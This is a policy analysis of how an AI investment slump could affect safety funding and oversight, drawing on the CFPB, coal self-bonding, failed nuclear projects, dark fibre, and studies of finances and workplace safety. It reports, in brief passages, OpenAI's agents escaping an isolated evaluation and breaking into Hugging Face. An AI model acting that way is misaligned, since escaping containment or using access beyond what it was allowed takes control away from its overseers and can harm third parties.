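The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from fees on the companies it oversees. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the bureau can draw that amount from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", up to a limit. Congress does not vote on the amount.

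This arrangement looked like nearly ideal protection, since a central bank is unlikely to go out of business. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's interest costs rose above its income, but it kept paying the bureau, and for three years the loss made no practical difference.

In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that "earnings" meant profits, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw no money from the Federal Reserve while the Fed was operating at a loss. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* describes the argument. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, was also the White House budget director and had been trying to lay off most of the bureau's staff. He accepted the opinion and told a court that the bureau might run out of money.

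Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled against Vought on 30 December. She read "earnings" as all the money the Federal Reserve takes in, rather than only its profit, and called the new theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, Fortune (2025) reported. Her injunction also barred mass layoffs. Consumer Finance Monitor's *District Court Refuses to Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB* (2025) reports that she assumed the Federal Reserve was still losing money, although the plaintiffs said it had returned to profit. If the plaintiffs were right, the bureau could have drawn its money under either definition.

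There is a serious case for Vought's reading. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that Jackson's definition conflicts with the law's wording and history, and creates a problem under the constitutional rule that Congress controls public spending. But the profits theory is hard to reconcile with what Congress was trying to do. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief against Vought, the court in a second case, in California, found it clear that Congress had "intended to create a steady stream of funding".

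The California judge, Edward Davila, ruled in March 2026 that the bureau's director has no authority to tell the Federal Reserve how to calculate its earnings. He ordered the bureau to keep requesting the funds it needs, with no end date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026). Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory in Rise Economy* (2026) notes that the decision permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion.

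Both district courts kept the money available, but they could not make the bureau's leaders want to use it. Congress had also used the tax law of July 2025 to cut the most the bureau could draw by nearly half, from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating costs.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

US law requires coal companies to restore the land they have mined and to guarantee that they can pay for it. Most buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if they can't, or put up collateral. But states could let a company that looked financially healthy guarantee the cost from its own finances, which is called self-bonding. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reports warnings that self-bonding had become riskier.

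Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal companies, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. At the worst point, bankrupt companies produced about half of the country's coal, according to Mining Technology. Self-bonds, which are companies' own promises to pay for clean-up, covered $3.86 billion nationwide at the time, and $2.4 billion of that came from companies in bankruptcy, according to Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*.

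State officials had little bargaining power by then. Wyoming accepted $75 million in place of Arch's guarantee of almost $500 million, and $61 million in place of Alpha's guarantee of more than $400 million, or about 15% of each, according to Public News Service (2016). If a state had insisted on proper bonds, the companies might have had to stop mining, leaving the state with the clean-up and without the jobs. The federal mining regulator did not advise states to stop accepting new self-bonds until May 2016, after all three companies had failed, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016).

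Wyoming was fairly lucky because Arch and Peabody kept mining, came out of bankruptcy and replaced their self-bonds with guarantees from other companies. The outcome was worse for miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. According to GAO, Alpha and two other bankrupt companies had self-insured against these miners' claims and left a federal fund to pay $865 million of benefits, though they had put up only $27.4 million of collateral. A tax on coal supports the fund, so falling coal production was reducing its income as it took on these costs.

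An AI company's promise to keep paying for its own safety team resembles a mining company's self-bond. The promise costs nothing extra while the company is rich, and if a regulator asks for a stronger financial guarantee during a crisis, the company may reply that providing one would bankrupt it. The comparison is imperfect because an abandoned mine keeps polluting, whereas a bankrupt AI developer might stop training models, though somebody would still have to look after the models it had already released.

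### Which features did the damage

The strongest evidence is against letting firms choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had to worry about losing thrifts because they could switch to another charter. Nuclear plants have no more lenient alternative to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so its licensees had to pay its fees even though they complained about them for years.

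Having few payers made the OTS's position worse, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. If two of the 95 reactors closed, the other 93 would each pay about 2% more. If New York's office had eight equal payers and two failed, the other six would each pay 33% more and might well demand a cap like the one Congress gave the nuclear industry.

The lack of a reserve did the most direct financial harm in the coal cases. Only the companies' own wealth backed their guarantees, so the guarantees lost most of their value in the same months that states needed them. An insurer's bond or a modest cash reserve would have been worth more than a very large company guarantee.

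The effect of a volatile fee base is harder to judge. The black lung fund's coal tax is the closest match to Koivula and Tlaie's charge on AI spending, and it brought in less just as the fund's costs rose. The NRC avoided this problem because it recalculates its fees every year to cover its costs, but it made the mistake of basing its hiring on a forecast of new reactors. A safety institute could make the same mistake with a forecast of AI investment, whatever kind of fee it charged.

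Political control did as much harm as any of these. The NRC lost staff while the companies that paid its fees were solvent, the FDA could not spend money it had already collected, and Vought tried to stop the CFPB from requesting money. With a compulsory fee, an AI safety institute would not depend on companies' goodwill, but ministers or legislators could still stop it from spending the money.

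## What abandoned public infrastructure costs and whether it can be reused

Power plants and data centres cost far more than any regulator does, and someone has to pay for them even if they aren't needed. Suppose an electricity company spends $1 billion on a gas plant for one large data centre and plans to recover the money in equal annual amounts over 30 years. If the data centre closes after ten years, the company has a stranded asset with about $667 million still to recover.

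The data centre's owner may owe an exit fee. A state regulator then usually decides how to split the remaining cost between the electricity company's shareholders and its other customers, who pay through their bills. Lenders lose money if the company goes bankrupt, and taxpayers lose if a government guaranteed the loans.

In Louisiana, the electricity company Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which would use twice as much power as New Orleans, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, about half the normal life of a gas plant, so Entergy's other customers could end up paying for the plants after that.

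Some AI projects are backed by private guarantees instead. Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data centre that two smaller companies are building for Anthropic. Google guarantees the bank financing, so if Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would probably have to. That loss would reach the public through pension funds that own Google shares, but it would hardly affect government budgets.

### Washington's five nuclear plants

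In the 1970s, public electricity companies in the Pacific Northwest expected demand to grow by 7% a year, which would have doubled it in ten years. It grew by 4% a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). By then the companies' joint agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System, had started building five nuclear plants. Their estimated cost rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982. As electricity companies raised their prices to cover the cost, customers used less power than expected, which made the plants look even less necessary.

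The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, backed nearly all the debt for plants 1, 2 and 3. For plants 4 and 5, the Supply System relied on "take-or-pay" contracts, in which 88 local electricity companies promised to pay whether or not the plants ever produced power.

By March 1981, when the Supply System last sold bonds for plants 4 and 5, it had borrowed $2.25 billion, the amount it had originally estimated both would cost. One plant was 16% complete and the other 11%, according to the SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988), and the estimated cost of the two had risen to almost $12 billion. Managers had rejected an internal estimate that the system's five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, and they never told investors about it. The bond documents replaced each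 demand forecast with a lower one without mentioning that the forecasts kept falling.

The Supply System cancelled both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that many of the local companies had no legal authority to sign the contracts. Two months later the Supply System defaulted on the $2.25 billion, which was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

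Accounts differ on how much the bondholders recovered. Financial History (2022) puts their settlements at $750 million, a third of what they had lent, while The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* says they got about 10 cents on the dollar. The lower figure may count unpaid interest as part of the loss, because $750 million is about a tenth of the $7 billion the bonds would have paid by maturity.

Electricity customers paid for the other three plants, only one of which opened. The Bonneville Power Administration's rates rose by 526% in four years, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. In 2020 Bonneville still paid $87 million towards the two unfinished plants, nearly four decades after work on them stopped. The Council expected those payments to end in 2028, but Bonneville has kept refinancing its nuclear debt, so they may last longer.

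### V.C. Summer

South Carolina put more of the risk on customers from the start. A state law let electricity companies charge them for new reactors during construction. State-owned Santee Cooper and the private company South Carolina Electric & Gas began building two reactors at the V.C. Summer site in 2013 and abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Several former executives were later convicted of fraud.

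Dominion Energy bought the private company's parent and agreed to charge customers about $22 a month less for the project than they had been paying. Its roughly 800,000 South Carolina customers were still paying off $2.3 billion in 2024, according to Holdman's *Here's how much SC is still paying for failed nuclear project*. The average household paid just over $8 a month, with about 15 years of payments left, and the charge did not appear separately on the bill. Dominion's customers also received refunds totalling $121 million, an average of about $110 each, though some cheques were for a few cents.

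Santee Cooper had no private shareholders to bear part of its $3.6 billion of debt, so its customers have been paying that off too. It may now recover much of the money. The investment firm Brookfield has offered $2.7 billion for the unfinished reactors, and the two sides have until the end of March 2028 to decide whether to complete the sale, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026).

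Brookfield's plan to revive the abandoned reactors depends partly on the AI boom. Collins (2025) reports in *South Carolina's state utility says private firm set to restart abandoned* that Brookfield could sell most of the power to customers such as data centres. The company also plans to apply for federal loans, so if the boom stalled, the reactors could be abandoned again and federal taxpayers could share the loss.

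Dominion and Santee Cooper are planning a joint gas plant. State regulators approved the $5 billion project in June 2026 and refused to cap its cost (Howland, 2026, *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project*). Similar plants had cost about $2 billion when Holdman wrote. The companies wanted the plant to serve a growing population and factories, so it might still be used if AI demand disappointed.

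### Whether the debt would crowd out safety work

Bonneville's $87 million payment in 2020 was slightly more than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for a fully equipped American testing centre. But the money came from electricity customers, whose bills would not have fallen if a federal science programme had been cut.

Federal loans are a more direct risk to taxpayers. In October 2026, the Energy Department conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion. Even a default on that loan probably wouldn't reduce CAISSI's budget, because under a 1990 law the Treasury covers unexpected losses on federal loans from permanent funding, not from that year's appropriations.

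Crowding out is more plausible where one department pays for both safety work and computing. Britain had a small test of this in August 2024, when a new government looking for savings shelved £1.3 billion of planned supercomputers and other computing projects. The same department kept funding UK AISI. Savings that large have to come from big projects, and these had hardly begun. A finished data centre with debts to repay would be harder to cut, and the department might then look for savings everywhere, including at the institute.

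A large failure can also use up an oversight body's time. In 1988 the SEC closed its investigation of the Washington bonds without bringing a case, partly because it had better uses for its staff. By then, lawyers for the bondholders' trustee alone had reportedly received $76 million. CAISSI, with a much smaller staff, could face similar demands if an AI company collapsed. For example, a bankruptcy court might ask it who could safely buy the company's models.

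The evidence therefore points to a weak effect on safety budgets, mostly through general spending cuts and distracted officials.

### The fibre that universities bought

Telecoms companies left behind an asset that was much easier to reuse. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre-optic cable in the United States grew about fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Demand grew only about fourfold. *Dark Fiber* (Corbato and Cotter, 2005) explains that companies laid so much partly because putting fifty or a hundred pairs of fibres in a trench cost little more than putting in one.

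More than 60 telecoms companies went bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM, and prices collapsed. In 2004 Tyco agreed to sell its undersea cable network to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million (Tyco International's *Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL* (2004)). The network had been worth more than $3 billion at the height of the boom (CRN's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*), so VSNL paid about 4% of that.

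American universities and research groups also acquired more than 27,000 route-miles of unused fibre, which let them run their own networks instead of renting capacity from telecoms companies. The University of Wyoming, in a town of 27,000 people, happened to be near a transcontinental cable. It bought a pair of fibres to Denver and got the same access to advanced research networks as universities in Denver. AT&T donated 8,000 route-miles to a group of southeastern universities.

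The cable was cheap, but using it was still expensive. National LambdaRail, a network that research universities built with technology companies, took more than three years and nearly $100 million of its members' money, according to Converge Digest. Universities in Florida went ahead without counting on state support because they expected the low prices to disappear, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Leveraging National LambdaRail*.

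Much of the other fibre may never have found a use. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Magorian, 2023) quotes an email in which Odlyzko wrote that this was his impression and asked whether anyone had solid figures. Cheap fibre clearly helped the universities, but their purchases show little about how much of the original investment society got back.

### Idle AI capacity so far

China has the best-known examples of empty AI data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies there had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Chinese media said that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Developers had put many of the buildings in remote places with cheap electricity, which suited training models, but customers increasingly wanted to run finished models in data centres close to their users.

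Reuters reported in July 2025 that usage was only 20% to 30%, that more than 100 Chinese projects had been cancelled in 18 months, and that officials planned a national network to sell the spare capacity.

Low average use can exaggerate waste, because networks and data centres both need spare capacity for busy periods. Fibre manufacturers complained about this exaggeration after the telecoms bust, when people often repeated that American networks used only 3% of their capacity. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traced that number to a March 2001 study by the bank Merrill Lynch, whose estimate for 2002 was 10.7%. The Chinese figures also date from 2025, and AI use has grown so much since then that some of the empty buildings have probably filled up.

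In the United States, the clearest signs so far are cancellations and delays. Microsoft paused $1 billion of data centres in Ohio in April 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures are weak evidence about demand, since residents often object to data centres that already have customers. A cancellation can prevent a stranded asset if it comes before the electricity company starts building.

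Demand forecasts also proved unreliable in Ohio. The electricity company AEP Ohio had received requests to connect 30 gigawatts of data centres. In July 2025 regulators approved new terms that make large data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they book, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The requests then fell to 13 gigawatts. Some developers had presumably asked for power at several sites while planning to build at only one.

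Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large customers, some with exit fees, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Like the take-or-pay contracts in Washington, exit fees protect other customers only if the courts uphold them and the company can pay. A fee could be worth very little if the company that owes it is a separate entity that owns only one data centre and goes bankrupt.

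Some of the electricity equipment would still be useful after a stall. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would help under many conditions, and that power plants might serve other customers. He thought much of the local equipment built for data centres would probably be unnecessary.

### What a public cloud would cost

Ramzanali wants governments to buy stranded data centres and turn them into a public cloud, which would rent out computing power at reasonable prices alongside private companies. He expects bargains from "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and from the companies that bigger firms set up to own data centres. National laboratories and state computing centres could bid at bankruptcy auctions. Researchers could apply for time through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that already gives them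 access to public and commercial computers.

His paper does not estimate the plan's cost. The table below is a rough estimate for a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model launched in 2022. It assumes that each chip, with its share of the servers and network, cost $40,000 new and sells for a tenth of that. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. The 25 staff cost $350,000 each, which is the Institute for Progress's figure for the testing centre. The amount for repairs, network and building is a guess.

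| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase, $40 million spread over three years | $13.3 million |
| Electricity | $9.8 million |
| Staff | $8.8 million |
| Repairs, network and building | $6.0 million |
| Total | $37.9 million |

If researchers kept the public cloud's chips busy 70% of the time, an hour of use on one chip would cost about 62 cents. At 20%, it would cost $2.16, assuming the site had to pay for its full electricity supply anyway. Similar chips in China rented for about $1.80 an hour in March 2025, down from more than $4 at their peak. The public cloud would cost less than $1.80 an hour if its chips were busy more than about a quarter of the time.

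But a crash that made data centres cheap to buy would also make chips cheap to rent. If rents fell to 50 cents an hour, the government would do better to rent chips than to buy a data centre, unless it could get one for almost nothing. Ramzanali mentions an alternative in which Congress would set up a scheme to lease companies' spare capacity.

The argument for buying is then mostly about control. Some critics of the research resource have warned that giving researchers credits for commercial clouds strengthens the few companies that own those clouds. A public owner could also allow tests that a commercial cloud's rules prohibit, and could keep operating if a cloud company failed.

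Ramzanali warns governments not to bid up the price of stranded data centres. A generous offer would in effect bail out the lenders, which he opposes. A government could reduce this risk by announcing a maximum price before the auction and withdrawing if someone else bid more.

### Why chips are a worse bargain than cable

The universities that bought old fibre could attach new transmission equipment to it, so the same fibre carried far more data as technology improved. A data centre's computing power comes from its chips, so the owner has to replace them to get the same benefit. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University writes that AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years and also wear out quickly under typical AI workloads, according to the Bulletin.

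Chips therefore lose much more value than fibre during a delay. If a chip's value halves every year, it would lose three quarters of its value during a bankruptcy case and a budget vote that together take two years. V.C. Summer's reactors could still be worth $2.7 billion when Brookfield came forward eight years after they were abandoned, because a reactor can run for decades.

The longest-lasting parts of a data centre are the building, cooling system and grid connection. A government might do better to buy these and install new chips later, although an older building may need expensive upgrades to power and cool them. If it wants the used chips, it should buy them quickly and plan to use them for only a few years.

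### Safety researchers and other customers

Academic safety researchers would probably gain the most. They could study the inner workings of open-weight models, train small models with deliberate flaws to see whether tests catch the flaws, or repeat a company's published experiments. Running a twentieth of the hypothetical site, about 350 chips, for a full year would cost $1.9 million.

Safety institutes would benefit less, because they mainly need access to unreleased models that developers keep on their own computers. METR used OpenAI's credits to run an OpenAI model, and a public cloud could have replaced those credits only if OpenAI had agreed to put the model there. Institutes could use the site to test open-weight models, including Chinese ones. They would need a very secure part of the site for tests of hacking ability, given that OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated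 evaluation in July 2026.

An institute should be careful about owning such a site, even as a gift, because running it would cost $24.6 million a year, about two and a half times CAISSI's budget. CAISSI would be better off as one of many customers of the site.

A fire sale would also be open to developers who want to avoid oversight. Kshirsagar doubts that three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware. That is reassuring about competition but less so about safety, since a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the 10²⁶ operations in New York's law in:

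10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A buyer with little revenue could get those chips for $40 million and stay outside New York's rules for large developers. Ramzanali's proposal for cloud companies to check their customers' identities would not cover someone who bought the chips outright. The buyer would still need people who can train a large model and 14 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide.

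The government could keep those chips away from such developers by buying some stranded data centres, but it could not afford to buy them all. Requiring anyone who sells large numbers of chips to report the buyers would be cheaper. Congress could start with sales of failed companies' assets, which bankruptcy courts already supervise.

### How to tell whether the reuse was worth it

Before bidding, the government should compare the full cost of each hour of useful work on the old chips with a quote for renting newer chips to do the same work. Comparing hourly prices alone would make the old chips look too cheap, because newer chips do more in an hour. Congress should also fund several years of running costs in advance, without taking the money from a safety institute's budget.

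After a year, usage would show whether researchers wanted the machines. If the chips were busy less than a quarter of the time, the public cloud would have cost more than renting at the 2025 Chinese price.

The best way to test whether the site had helped safety would be to compare safety researchers who narrowly won time on the machines with those who narrowly missed out. If most of the unsuccessful applicants ran their experiments on rented chips anyway, the public cloud would have saved its users money without adding much research. High usage would not prove that the site had helped, because researchers will use cheap chips even for work of little value.

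## Whether AI companies short of money would cut safety first

Many of the people who know most about making AI models safe work for developers whose data centres might be sold at a steep discount if the boom stalled. Neither charities nor governments could quickly replace these experts. A developer short of cash would decide for itself how many of them to keep.

### The incentives of a company short of cash

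Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) explains why safety spending is easy to cut. Its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, and serious accidents are rare, so a manager who cancels a precaution usually saves money and sees nothing go wrong that year. But when an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

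AI developers also have large bills that they can't easily reduce. If Anthropic backed out of its commitments to buy computing power, for example, its suppliers could sue. A company can shrink a safety team or shorten testing much faster, and shorter testing lets it start selling the model sooner.

On the other hand, banks and hospitals won't buy a model that leaks their data, and the EU can fine a developer that breaks its AI Act. Insurers may charge more for a company with a bad record. Much safety work also improves the product, because a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the workplace injury rate, which is a typical difference between workplaces, was associated with a 6.1% lower company value.

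The threat of lawsuits gives a company less reason to spend on safety as it gets closer to bankruptcy. Suppose a safety programme costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. The programme prevents $200 million of expected damage a year. A company worth $100 billion would have to pay for all of that damage, so the programme saves it more than it costs. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so the programme saves its shareholders only $20 million a year, and they would be better off without it.

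### Evidence from airlines and factories

Economists have used industries that record their accidents to test whether poorer companies are less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) the year before. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, how much it flew abroad or in Alaska, and the general improvement in air safety over the period.

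A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to attribute the result to some airlines having managers who were better at both profits and safety.

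The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. When Rose compared each of them with its own record over time, the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents. She found no clear effect among the largest airlines, but had too little data to show that the groups differed. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. She also found no detectable rise in accidents in bad years for the industry as a whole, which is somewhat reassuring about the effects of an industry-wide slump.

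Cohn and Wardlaw had much more data. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6% the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than existing estimates of how much inspections that end in fines reduce injuries. Injuries did not rise before the debt did, so companies probably weren't borrowing to cover the cost of accidents.

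They warn that this result alone is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, so they also looked at three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with profits abroad a windfall.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
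- In the 2000s oil prices swung widely, which changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with more debt. These estimates suggest that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test is the weakest because it covers only 19 companies, but three unrelated events are unlikely to have shown the same pattern by chance.

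### Later studies that complicate the picture

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over its spending and press for savings, and workplace safety gets worse. AI companies that have borrowed to build data centres could face the same pressure, since their lenders have little reason to value a safety team.

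But pressure from shareholders can have a similar effect on companies that are not short of money. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel found that employees had heavier workloads and more injuries at companies whose profits met or only just beat analysts' forecasts. Injury rates were about 12% higher than at other companies, according to Magelssen (2017). In *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2022), Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines became more dangerous under publicly traded owners, mostly where productivity rose fastest.

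Higher debt doesn't always make companies more dangerous. Private equity firms usually load the companies they buy with debt, yet in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found a large, lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of listed American companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the drop at 11% to 15%. Companies whose injuries fell more were also more likely to return to the stock market, so the new owners profited from the improvement.

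A study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). The riskiest airlines were close to their profit targets. If AI companies behave the same way, the greatest risk to safety might come well before bankruptcy, when a company can still meet its targets by making small cuts.

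Evidence from mining best explains the mixed results. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2025), Charles, Johnson and colleagues followed American metal mines through three decades of changing world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 1.5% and safety violations by 1.3%. The mine had more money, but each hour spent on safety training now meant giving up more valuable output. When the price rose for a different metal, mined by another part of the same company, the first mine had more money but no new reason to hurry, and its injuries fell.

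A lack of money and a rush to produce can each make work more dangerous. In a slump, a mine has less reason to rush because metal prices are low. An AI company in a funding stall could be short of money and still in a rush, because customers would still want better models and rivals would still be making them.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. They concern frequent, countable harms, mostly to a company's own workers, who can quit or ask for higher pay. An AI accident may hurt people who never dealt with the company, so the company has less reason to be careful. Outside the EU, few governments inspect AI developers the way federal inspectors watched the large airlines Rose studied.

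### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs when interest rates rose and advertising weakened in 2022. Several of them also cut teams that worked on ethics or safety.

| Company | Cuts overall | Cuts to safety and ethics teams |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About 50% of staff | About 15% of trust and safety staff, and nearly all of the AI ethics team |
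| Meta, autumn 2022 | 13% of staff | All of the Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Just under 5% of staff | All of the ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people to seven |

Elon Musk bought Twitter with the help of about $13 billion of debt, which cost the company more than $1 billion a year in interest, and he needed advertisers to stay. At first, he cut trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse and illegal posts, less deeply than their colleagues. But the company eventually cut its safety engineers from 279 to 55, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. That 80% cut was about the same as the one Musk reported for the whole company. Trust and safety staff as a whole, including contractors, fell by 30%.

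All three companies made much deeper cuts than average to small teams that thought about future harms. The comparison overstates the loss, because closing a team of seven counts as a 100% cut even if hundreds of other people do related work. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules, and said it was increasing its spending on responsible AI. Meta also continued some of this work in other teams.

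Meta and Microsoft weren't short of cash either. Meta made a profit of $23 billion in 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in the same month as its layoffs. They were cutting costs to please investors and moving money into AI, which is closer to what Caskey and Ozel describe than to a company trying to survive. Only Twitter had serious money trouble, and its new owner's strong views about moderation probably mattered as much as the debt.

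These layoffs suggest that a struggling AI company would keep the safety staff whose work customers notice, such as those who stop a chatbot from insulting people or leaking data. Fewer people would defend the jobs of researchers studying how to control the more capable models of three years from now.

### Safety teams that closed during a boom

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

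OpenAI was growing quickly, and investors had valued it at more than $80 billion that February. It had money but was short of chips, and any chip the superalignment team used couldn't serve customers or train the next model. The mines in the study by Charles and colleagues faced the same trade-off between safety and production when metal prices rose. A stall might even help the safety researchers who kept their jobs, because a company would give up little by lending them idle chips.

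The pattern continued in 2026. In February, while the boom was still strong, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit and warned of risks (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In July OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). A single executive might bring safety concerns into research earlier, or might settle conflicts between research and safety before anyone else heard about them.

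Later that month, OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, according to a Financial Times report covered in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks. Constantin argues that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would not show the change. The company had called it streamlining before a share sale.

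### What companies have done since shares fell

No leading AI company appears to have laid off safety staff to save money since the sell-off began in October. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, but for what it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers said the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). The dispute became public within a week of Nvidia's record share price, so falling shares can't explain it. But a slump would make researchers more afraid to speak out, since they would have fewer other jobs to go to.

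Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning helps protect the company from investors who might later claim they weren't told of the risks, but doesn't commit it to spending anything on safety. Mowshowitz reads the document as playing down both the danger and how much Anthropic would pay to reduce it. By his account, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow its development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. Critics interviewed in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) expect the stock market to test Anthropic's commitment to safety.

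Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so it is not a good test of what a company short of money would do. OpenAI may become a better test if its revenue stays flat. In November it too was bringing in evaluators, whom *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) called "somewhat embedded".

The companies have also shown some restraint. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and they now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems by mid-2027, years earlier than intended. *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), a 凤凰网 commentary that describes the statement, adds that each company has halted some of its frontier development. It gives few details, and a halt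 also saves money, so it's hard to know how much restraint a company would show if caution were expensive.

### Whether risk would fall along with investment

If companies had less to spend, they would train fewer of the largest models, so some dangerous abilities would arrive later and testers would have longer with each model. For people who worry mainly about the next generation of AI, these benefits could easily outweigh the loss of some safety staff.

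Existing models would remain. Chips a company no longer needed for training could run more copies of its current models, and someone would still have to watch for misuse and fix newly discovered flaws. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after its maker fails, and the maker can't recall it or force users to install a safer version.

Existing abilities are also getting cheaper very quickly. Suppose the price of a given ability fell tenfold a year. Someone whose AI budget had shrunk by 90% could then buy as much of that ability as before after one year. Research budgets would shrink in a stall, so prices might fall more slowly, but even if they fell only threefold a year, the wait would be:

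12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 25 months

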